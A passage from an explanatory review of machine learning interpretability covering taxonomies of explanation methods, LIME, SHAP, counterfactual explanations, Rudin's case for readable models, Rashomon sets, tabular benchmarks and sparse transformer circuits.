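Zhang and colleagues classify methods along three dimensions. The first is whether a method is passive, examining a network after training, or active, changing the network's design or training to make it easier to explain. The second is the type of explanation, which may be examples, attributions, "hidden semantics" (the meaning of units or layers inside the network) or rules. The third is scope, which runs from local explanations of one output to global explanations of the model's behaviour as a whole, with rules that hold for a group of similar inputs in between. Their overview lists no active method that produces local rules and no passive method that explains a whole network by examples.

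Gilpin and colleagues classify explanations by what they describe. Some describe processing, or why a particular input leads to a particular output, much as a programmer might trace the steps of a program. Others describe representation, or what information the network contains, which is more like examining a program's data structures. The third category is explanation-producing systems, which developers design to be easier to explain. It overlaps with the other two because such a system may make either its processing or its representations easier to follow.

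Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, review more than 300 works and cover only methods that study the inside of a network. They sort these by the part that each method explains:

- individual weights
- neurons, which are the network's units
- subnetworks, which are groups of connected units
- representations, which are patterns of activation across a layer.

Räuker and colleagues classify methods first by part of the network, then by whether researchers apply them during training (intrinsic) or afterwards (post-hoc). They use this order because how a method operates on the network usually matters more to an engineer than when it is applied. They leave out methods that treat the network as a black box or score its inputs, although they do not consider these less valuable.

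Five familiar kinds of explanation show how differently the classification schemes work. The decision tree here is one extracted from a trained network by observing the network's outputs. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image. A concept detector is a unit or pattern of activation that responds to something recognisable, such as stripes.

| Explanation | Zhang and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Räuker and colleagues |
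|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted decision tree | Passive, rule, global | Processing | Outside the scheme |
| Saliency map | Passive, attribution, usually local | Processing | Outside the scheme |
| Counterfactual | Passive, rule, local | Not listed, but closest to processing | Outside the scheme |
| Internal concept detector | Passive, global, and either hidden semantics or attribution | Representation | Neurons or representations, post hoc |
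| Language model's written reasoning | No category | Closest to explanation-producing systems | Representations, intrinsic |

How a decision tree is classified depends on where it came from. If the tree makes the decisions itself, there is no network to explain, so the schemes for explaining networks do not cover it. If developers train a network to behave like a tree, Zhang and colleagues class the method as active, while Räuker and colleagues put it under subnetworks. Zhong notes that the same rule needs different evidence in different settings. A reader cannot tell from the rule alone whether it is the mechanism, as in a rule list that makes the predictions, or an approximation that may be wrong, as in a tree extracted from another model.

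The scheme of Räuker and colleagues excludes saliency maps because they score inputs. It includes the same kind of calculation when researchers apply it to units inside the network, as a post-hoc method for neurons. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes saliency maps, which show which parts of the input mattered, from decision trees, which also show how the model used them. A map that highlights both a mushroom's gills and the board behind it does not show whether the board counted for or against "edible".

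A concept detector can fall into two of Zhang and colleagues' categories, depending on how researchers use it. In network dissection, they compare a unit's activations with images in which people have labelled objects, materials and colours. This gives the unit a meaning, so the method counts as hidden semantics. In TCAV, they find a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, such as stripes, then measure how sensitive the output "zebra" is to that direction. Zhang and colleagues call this attribution because it scores how much the concept matters to the output. Gilpin and colleagues put both methods under representation.

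Written reasoning is the hardest kind of explanation to classify. Zhang and colleagues have no category for it. Gilpin and colleagues discuss systems that write a sentence beginning with "because", but developers trained those networks for this purpose on explanations written by people, whereas a present-day chatbot writes reasoning whenever a user asks for it. Räuker and colleagues place such text under internal representations, among models that explain themselves. This placement is odd because the text is an output, and they say it is very unclear how accurately it describes the model's decision-making.

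Only Zhong's framework makes that doubt part of the classification. It treats each new claim in a model's written reasoning as a candidate that needs evidence from elsewhere. But Zhong classified the methods alone, and compared the framework with two other frameworks on only three methods. Nobody has yet tested whether other people would classify methods the same way.

None of these labels means that an explanation is true. Gilpin and colleagues say that some methods in their processing category justify a network's outputs without representing how the network reached them.

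### What people ask of a good explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations can fit any finite set of decisions, although only one matches the process that produced them. They do not think everyone needs the true explanation. If a service robot surprises its user, an explanation the user will accept may be better, provided it fits what the robot does, whereas someone investigating a crash needs the true one.

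The names of other properties are less settled. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas that researchers use to measure explanations and found that different papers may call the same property "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity".

"Completeness" has at least two meanings. For Gilpin and colleagues, a complete explanation lets people predict a system's behaviour in many situations. Other researchers call a feature attribution complete if its scores add up to the change in the output:

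a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ = f(x) − f(x₀)

Here x is the input, x₀ is a reference input such as a blank image, and aᵢ is the score for feature i. Suppose the mushroom network's score for "edible" is 0.1 for a blank image and 0.9 for the death cap on the table. The feature scores must then total 0.8. An attribution meets this condition if it gives 0.8 to the wood and 0 to the mushroom, or the reverse, so it can be complete in this sense and still be badly unfaithful.

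Subhash and colleagues describe simplicity in terms of how much mental effort an explanation takes, but the formulas mostly measure its size, such as the number of rules or important features. Stability usually means that a small change to the input does not change the explanation much. Murdoch and colleagues also want an interpretation to be stable under reasonable changes to the data and the model, and they advise against interpreting parts of a model that are not stable.

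"Relevance" is ambiguous too. Murdoch and colleagues call an explanation relevant if it gives its audience insight. Watson and Floridi, whose framework Erasmus and colleagues describe, call it relevant if the elements it cites were responsible for the output, which is closer to faithfulness. Subhash and colleagues add homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. For example, a lender's explanations could be accurate on average but wrong more often for one ethnic group than for another.

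An explanation cannot always have all of these properties. Simplicity and faithfulness conflict even in a tiny model. Suppose a network outputs 1, for "poisonous", if a mushroom has both white gills and a ring on its stem, and 0 otherwise. A simple explanation of an output of 1 gives each feature a single score, equal to the drop in the output when that feature is absent. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, but removing both features also lowers the output by only 1. Giving each feature 0.5 corrects the total but understates the effect of removing either one alone, and no other pair of scores gets all three effects right.

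The sentence "it is poisonous only if it has both" avoids the problem here and is just as easy to read. But a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs can respond differently to more than a billion combinations, and there may be no short sentence that covers them all. Any explanation brief enough to read would then be wrong about some of them.

Stability conflicts with completeness, in the sense of scores that add up, whenever a network is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Suppose an invisible change to a photograph lowers the network's score for "dog" from 0.95 to 0.05. The feature scores for "dog" must then fall by 0.9 in total. An explanation that stayed nearly the same would be stable, but its scores would no longer add up. Subhash and colleagues note that some methods also give explanations that change faster than the network's output does. An unstable explanation may therefore come from a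 weakness in the network or a fault in the explanation method, and telling which requires also checking how much the output changed.

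## Explaining a trained network from its inputs and outputs

Anyone who can run the mushroom network can learn something about it without reading its weights. For example, they can cover the table in the photograph, run the network again and see whether its output changes from "edible" to "poisonous". LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are post-hoc methods that develop this idea. They describe how a trained network's outputs depend on its inputs, but not the computation in between.

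### The case for leaving the network as it is

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that developers should use whatever model is accurate enough for the task and explain it separately. For example, they doubt that any short set of rules could judge well whether a sentence expresses a good or bad opinion, because the vocabulary is so large and words alter each other's meaning so much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that people can read directly, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

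A method that works on any model also has practical advantages. A company can replace its model without teaching staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare two very different models using the same kind of explanation. The explanation can use words even if the network represents them as long lists of numbers. Its length can also vary to suit the user. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

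Another argument starts from what the person affected by a decision may want. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that someone refused a loan can understand the decision, contest it, and find out how to get a better result next time, all without knowing the system's internal logic. Even a toy network in their paper has 941 weights, and a list of them would not help the applicant do any of this.

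Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that experts such as doctors often explain their judgements in ways that differ from how they reached them. People rely on these explanations anyway, so it is unclear why explanations of a network should have to meet a higher standard. Lipton took the same fact as a warning that explanations can mislead.

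Hatherley and colleagues concede part of this. They describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when his real worry is his own role. He will still say no if the money turns up. Similarly, if a lender tells an applicant she was rejected because of her income, but its model rejected her because of her postcode, she can get a better-paid job and be refused again. So a useful explanation can omit the network's calculations, but it has to be right about what the network would do with different inputs.

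Ribeiro and colleagues, who support post-hoc explanation, accept that a readable model may be better if it is just as accurate or if the law requires an exact explanation. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin go further and say that any explanation simpler than the network must be wrong about it somewhere.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* They assumed that a network too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

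1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.

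The weights in the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the explanation g, among a family G of simple models, that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, x the original photograph, z an altered copy, z′ the list of patches visible in that copy, and πₓ(z) the copy's weight. L is large if the explanation predicts the network's scores badly, especially for copies close to the original. Ω measures how complex the explanation is. Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out explanations with more than a set number of patches or words by making Ω infinite for them.

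Suppose the photograph of the death cap has two patches, the table and the mushroom. The network's score for "edible" is 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with only the table, 0.20 with only the mushroom, and 0.15 with neither. The linear model 0.15 + 0.70 × table + 0.05 × mushroom matches all four scores. The table raises the score 14 times as much as the mushroom does.

A good explanation, as LIME defines it, is short enough to read and matches the network near the input, even if it matches poorly elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and small linear models that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on average, but the models were far simpler than a modern network.

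A linear model also cannot capture all of a network's behavior near an input. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a network classified "This is not bad" as positive, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination was positive. Hiding patches of an image cannot explain why a network labels sepia photographs "retro", because the patches left visible are still sepia.

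Someone must also decide how large the neighbourhood is. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve around the same point. The lines sloped up or down depending on how much of the curve each fit included, so different explanations would lead a person to raise or lower the same number.

### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people notice a spurious feature. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

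The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or background.

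| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least one student must have named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27.

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it could not show whether explanations lower trust only in unreliable models.

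Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied partly on words that happened to be more common in one group of posts, such as "Posting" in message headers, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts. The second was trained on data with many of these words removed, and scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People recruited online who were not machine learning experts compared explanations of the two and usually picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. They also usually picked it when shown explanations from a cruder method, though less often than with LIME. Later studies of users have had more mixed results.

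### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It scores each input feature using Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. SHAP treats the features as the members and the change in the model's prediction as the winnings.

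A feature's contribution may depend on which other features the model already has, so the method averages over every order in which the features could arrive. The score for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is any subset of F that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

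Suppose a model predicts that a pneumonia patient's risk of dying is 10% with neither asthma nor old age, 6% with asthma only, 25% with old age only, and 19% with both. We can explain the 19% by starting from 10% and adding the two features one at a time, in both orders.

| Order | Change from asthma | Change from old age |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma first | 10% to 6%, or −4 points | 6% to 19%, or +13 points |
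| Old age first | 25% to 19%, or −6 points | 10% to 25%, or +15 points |
| Average | −5 points | +14 points |

The scores add up to 9 points, which is exactly the difference between 10% and 19%.

This correctly describes the model, but not the effect of asthma on patients. A score of −5 means that the model predicts a lower risk when the record mentions asthma. The models in the pneumonia case did this because asthmatic patients had received better care. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous could use the score to catch the problem, but one who took it for a medical finding might send the patient home. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* encourages treating such scores as medical findings. It advises researchers to choose the best model first and then interpret its clinical features with SHAP or LIME, and says that interpretability can turn statistical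 predictions into "clinical insights". Interpretability can do this only if the model learned something true about the disease, and the scores cannot establish whether it did.

Lundberg and Lee want scores to have three properties, and they show that only Shapley values have all three. First, the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall.

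The scores are unique only after someone has decided what a missing feature means. In the example, the starting point was a patient with neither condition. SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction and treats a missing feature as unknown, averaging over the values it might have. To simplify this averaging, researchers often assume that features are independent, so the average may include patients who do not exist, such as pregnant 80-year-olds.

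The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it weights the altered copies by a particular formula. Other weights can give different scores. In the pneumonia example, a version of LIME that gave almost no weight to the patient with neither condition would produce scores of about −6 for asthma and +13 for old age. These scores measure the effect of removing one feature from this patient, which can also be useful to know, whereas Shapley values average a feature's effect over all the sets S.

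### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues give this example of a counterfactual explanation: an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan, and with £45,000 she would have been offered one. To find such a statement, they keep the network's weights fixed and search for a new input x′ that is close to the real input x but gives the desired output y′:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

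The first term penalises an output that differs from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts features such as income and age on a common scale. Minimizing this distance also tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

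Suppose the same applicant could also have got the loan by reducing her debts from £9,000 to £5,000. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the change in income has a distance of 1.5 and the change in debt a distance of 2. The search will therefore return the £15,000 increase in income, although she might find it much easier to pay off £4,000 of debt. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

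On this view, a good explanation is the smallest change that would have produced the result the person wanted. It holds only for the model that made the decision, and only if everything else stays the same. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may be refused again if the model also counts years with the same employer.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. A black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed to score 33.5 and be white. For the three white students, only the exam score had to change, although the same network was using race. A counterfactual that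 changes race shows that the prediction depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race.

Like Shapley scores, counterfactuals describe the model and not the world. In another example, a woman's predicted risk of diabetes would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. Changing her insulin level would not necessarily change her chance of getting the disease.

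Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since found one, although it suggested that companies describe how different data would have affected the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the Dun & Bradstreet case, people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A single counterfactual might not be enough for that, since it includes only the data it changes.

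### How widely people use these methods

Shapley values are now common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, reports that 81% of those using AI applied some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most common (72%), followed by Shapley values (64%). Many of these firms were not explaining neural networks. Gradient boosting, which usually combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses.

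In medical research, the use of explanation methods varies greatly by field. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found them in 22 studies, about a third of those it reviewed. Of these, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME, and use rose markedly in 2025. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, half of the 121 studies used explanation methods: 45 ranked features, nine used SHAP, three used counterfactuals and one used LIME. Explanations were rarer in two other reviews. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in 40 of 213 studies, and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found them in 16 of 169.

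A large part of the case for these methods was that they could explain individual decisions, but researchers do not always use them that way. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies with explanations, most often from SHAP. The studies usually ranked features across all patients instead of explaining the prediction for an individual patient.

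Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Twenty-four of them used feature attribution, the most popular kind, and named 16 different techniques. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. About three-quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were.

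## Using models people can follow

When people can read a model directly, developers do not have to check whether a separate explanation is faithful, because the model is its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models. Her critics doubt that readable models are accurate enough, and whether they are depends heavily on the kind of data.

### Rudin's argument

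In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the black box does. If the explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs, such as 10% of them if it agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Rudin concludes that people who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot trust the explanation or the model.

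An explanation that always predicts a model's output correctly may still give the wrong reason for it. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so race would help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

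Rudin also has practical objections. A saliency map can highlight nearly the same pixels in a photograph whether it is explaining the label "husky" or the label "flute". A judge who cannot see how COMPAS works may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

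### When an inexact explanation is good enough

Rudin's premise holds for an explanation that substitutes for the whole model, but people also make smaller claims about models. One such claim, from the LIME example, is that greying out the table lowered the mushroom network's score for "edible" from 0.90 to 0.20. This claim is true and far simpler than the network, though too incomplete for anyone to classify mushrooms with it.

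The 90% example is also a weaker objection than it looks, because a bank can run its network and the explanation on the same 1,000 loan applications and find the 100 on which they disagree. It can then withhold the explanation for those 100 and ask a loan officer to review them. This check would not catch an explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason, as ProPublica's model may have done, so that objection is harder to answer.

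People often rely on accounts they know to be inexact. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the basic laws of physics are often not enough to explain large-scale phenomena such as the shapes of galaxies, so physicists use simplified theories. The researchers would also accept an opaque network that imitates a physical simulation, provided physicists understand where it is valid and how it fails. A loan applicant who receives a short list of scores as an explanation usually doesn't know where it is valid or how it fails. An explanation can therefore be inexact and still trustworthy, but people have good reason to be cautious when they don't know where it is inexact.

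Rudin accepts that inexact explanations can expose faults. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which described the equipment, not the disease. She writes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this. Her deeper disagreement with defenders of post-hoc explanation is over whether anyone needed a black box.

### How readable models work

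**Rule lists** are the easiest to follow. Rudin gives this one, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

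A program called CORELS learned the list from data by minimising this quantity:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

λ sets how much accuracy CORELS gives up for a shorter list. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules misclassifies 340 of 1,000 people. Its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that corrected six of those errors would raise the total to 0.334 + 0.04 = 0.374, so CORELS would leave it out. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may use 200 where five would work as well. CORELS finds the list with the lowest possible total, and on these data it took less than a minute.

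On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error. That is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owner published it.

**Scoring systems** give each fact a whole number of points and add them up. Doctors have devised hundreds of them. A program called RiskSLIM learns them from data, using points between −10 and 10 and a method that penalizes each fact included. One of its models for predicting arrest has five facts, worth 1 or −1 point each. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to be less accurate. For example, three weights of 0.4 would each round to zero, although together they add 1.2.

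A readable model can still be a bad one. A scoring system from 1928 predicted that people were more likely to violate parole if they were a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", though readers could at least see that it used these categories and object to them.

**Generalised additive models**, or GAMs, allow curves where a scoring system has only fixed points. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is:

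log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the prediction. When the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, the left side can be the predicted price itself. A person can plot every curve and read the whole model from the plots.

Suppose a model of pneumonia deaths has a β₀ of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 80 years old adds 1.1, which raises the risk to 25%. Asthma subtracts 0.5, which lowers it to 17%. A doctor who sees the asthma curve can recognise the dangerous pattern from the pneumonia case and flatten the curve by hand.

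A plain GAM cannot represent the effect of a drug that helps the young and harms the old, because the effect of the dose depends on age. Developers can add a term that combines dose and age, and draw it as a coloured grid. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GAM that learns its curves from many small decision trees, can include such terms. Patterns that involve three or more features are harder to draw, and the usual EBM leaves them out.

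**Prototype networks** apply a similar idea to images. During training, the network selects parts of training photographs as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin stresses that the network actually computes its scores this way. Ordinary network layers still measure the similarity, though, so a person can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it matched their colour, shape or something else.

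**Concept bottleneck models** first estimate concepts that people have named, then use those estimates to produce an answer. A mushroom classifier might estimate whether the gills are white and whether the stem has a ring, then classify the mushroom from those estimates alone. An expert who sees that the gills are brown can correct the estimate, and the model updates its answer. However, people must label the concepts in the training photographs, and the part of the model that estimates them is still an ordinary network, which could learn to predict white gills whenever a photograph contains moss.

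### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's main theoretical reason for expecting readable models to be accurate is that many datasets allow a large number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class F whose training loss is within a small margin θ of the best:

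R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

L is the loss and f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. Suppose L is the share of patients that a model misclassifies, the best model misclassifies 200 of 1,000, and θ is 0.01. Any model with at most 210 errors is in the set, so a rule list with 207 errors belongs to it and a linear model with 230 does not.

The more good models there are, the better the chance that at least one of them is simple. In one example, there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of all the models, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models were good, there would have to be 5,156 simple models for that chance to be as low.

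Semenova and colleagues call the random-sample assumption artificial but argue that it may still approximate how simple models are spread among complex ones. They also derive a result that instead requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it. Either assumption is plausible for a table of medical facts, but neither is for short rules about the pixels of a photograph, which would all fail for much the same reason no matter how many good networks existed.

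The Rashomon set that matters most depends on future data, so nobody can measure it directly. But if very different methods get similar scores on a dataset, the set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for. In all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues examined, allowing more complex decision trees or polynomials reduced the training error at first and then made little difference.

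Noise in the data is one likely reason that simpler models can perform well. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can predict both outcomes from those records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that anyone who suspects noise in a dataset should expect simpler models to perform well. In an interview for Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that data about loans, crime and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models.

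Readability can also help people improve a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. When she showed simple models to the power engineers, they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy much more than changing the method had. Nobody tested whether engineers could have done the same with explanations of a black box, so the case does not show that only readable models could have helped.

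### What readability costs on tables

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each fact. Some of it strongly supports Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with several black boxes on survey answers and tested them on 88,413 people. The EBM scored 0.8430. Two gradient-boosting programs, XGBoost and CatBoost, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a neural network scored 0.8432. TabICL scored highest, at 0.8440. It is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on a very large number of other tables, often artificial ones, that then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. TabICL took about 19 minutes to make predictions for everyone in the test, and the EBM took a tenth of a second.

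Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, testing seven GAMs and seven common models on 20 datasets. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but black boxes could still be somewhat more accurate on average.

TabArena, a continually updated benchmark, suggests that they are. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for *TabArena* and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo, a rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means a model should win ten times for each loss. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

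*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 99 entries in a report dated 31 October 2026. The table below shows five of them. The last column, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) calls improvability, shows how much lower the error of each dataset's best model was than the entry's, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
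| LightGBM | Gradient boosting | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM | Readable | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many decision trees | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 34% |

The EBM, LightGBM and linear entries each combine several tuned versions of the model, so the readable ones are harder to follow than a single version would be. An EBM with default settings has a rating of 1,191.

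By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The gap with LightGBM is modest, since it and the EBM have similar improvability, but the gap with Kumo-Tabular is large enough to matter. If the EBM's error on some dataset were 0.100 and the gap were average, the best model's error would be about 0.079. When Rudin wrote in 2018 that there was often no significant difference on structured data, she was comparing simple models with boosted trees, random forests and the neural networks of the time, before foundation models raised the standard.

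Elo is based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so it can make a trivial advantage look decisive. In the cardiovascular comparison, a difference of 0.001 would count as a win for TabICL over the EBM. Rankings also depend on which datasets are used. XGBoost is far ahead of the EBM on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. But *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the EBM ranked above XGBoost on regression datasets from another collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark.

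Choosing among readable models is also difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets from the Penn collection. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, were usually best for regression. No method was consistently best for classification. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

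Developers can also make neural networks that work with tabular data easier to understand. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others.

Erickson and colleagues limited TabArena to datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, and left distribution shift for later work. This matters for trust because a model can score higher by using a spurious feature that holds throughout a dataset, as the mushroom network did. The scores also don't reflect a person's ability to find and correct faults in a readable model. TabArena measures how much predictive performance a readable model loses on data like the training data, and the loss in use could be larger or smaller.

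A developer with tabular data can train an EBM and a strong black box on her own data and compare their accuracy. For cardiovascular screening, the EBM was almost as accurate as the black box.

### Images and language

The case for readable models is much weaker for images. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, but that was true of the networks of 2018 and 2019. One of her main examples is identifying birds, a task in which experts already point to heads and feathers. It is less clear what the prototypes should be when a doctor's judgement depends on the texture of a whole scan.

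Researchers have made small language models easier to read, but training them this way takes a lot of computing power. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

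To see whether this helped, they devised 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed unit's activation with its average. The remaining units formed the circuit for that task. At equal performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

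One task was to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task had 12 units and nine connections. One unit detected a quotation mark, and another registered whether it was single or double. A later part of the network found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text.

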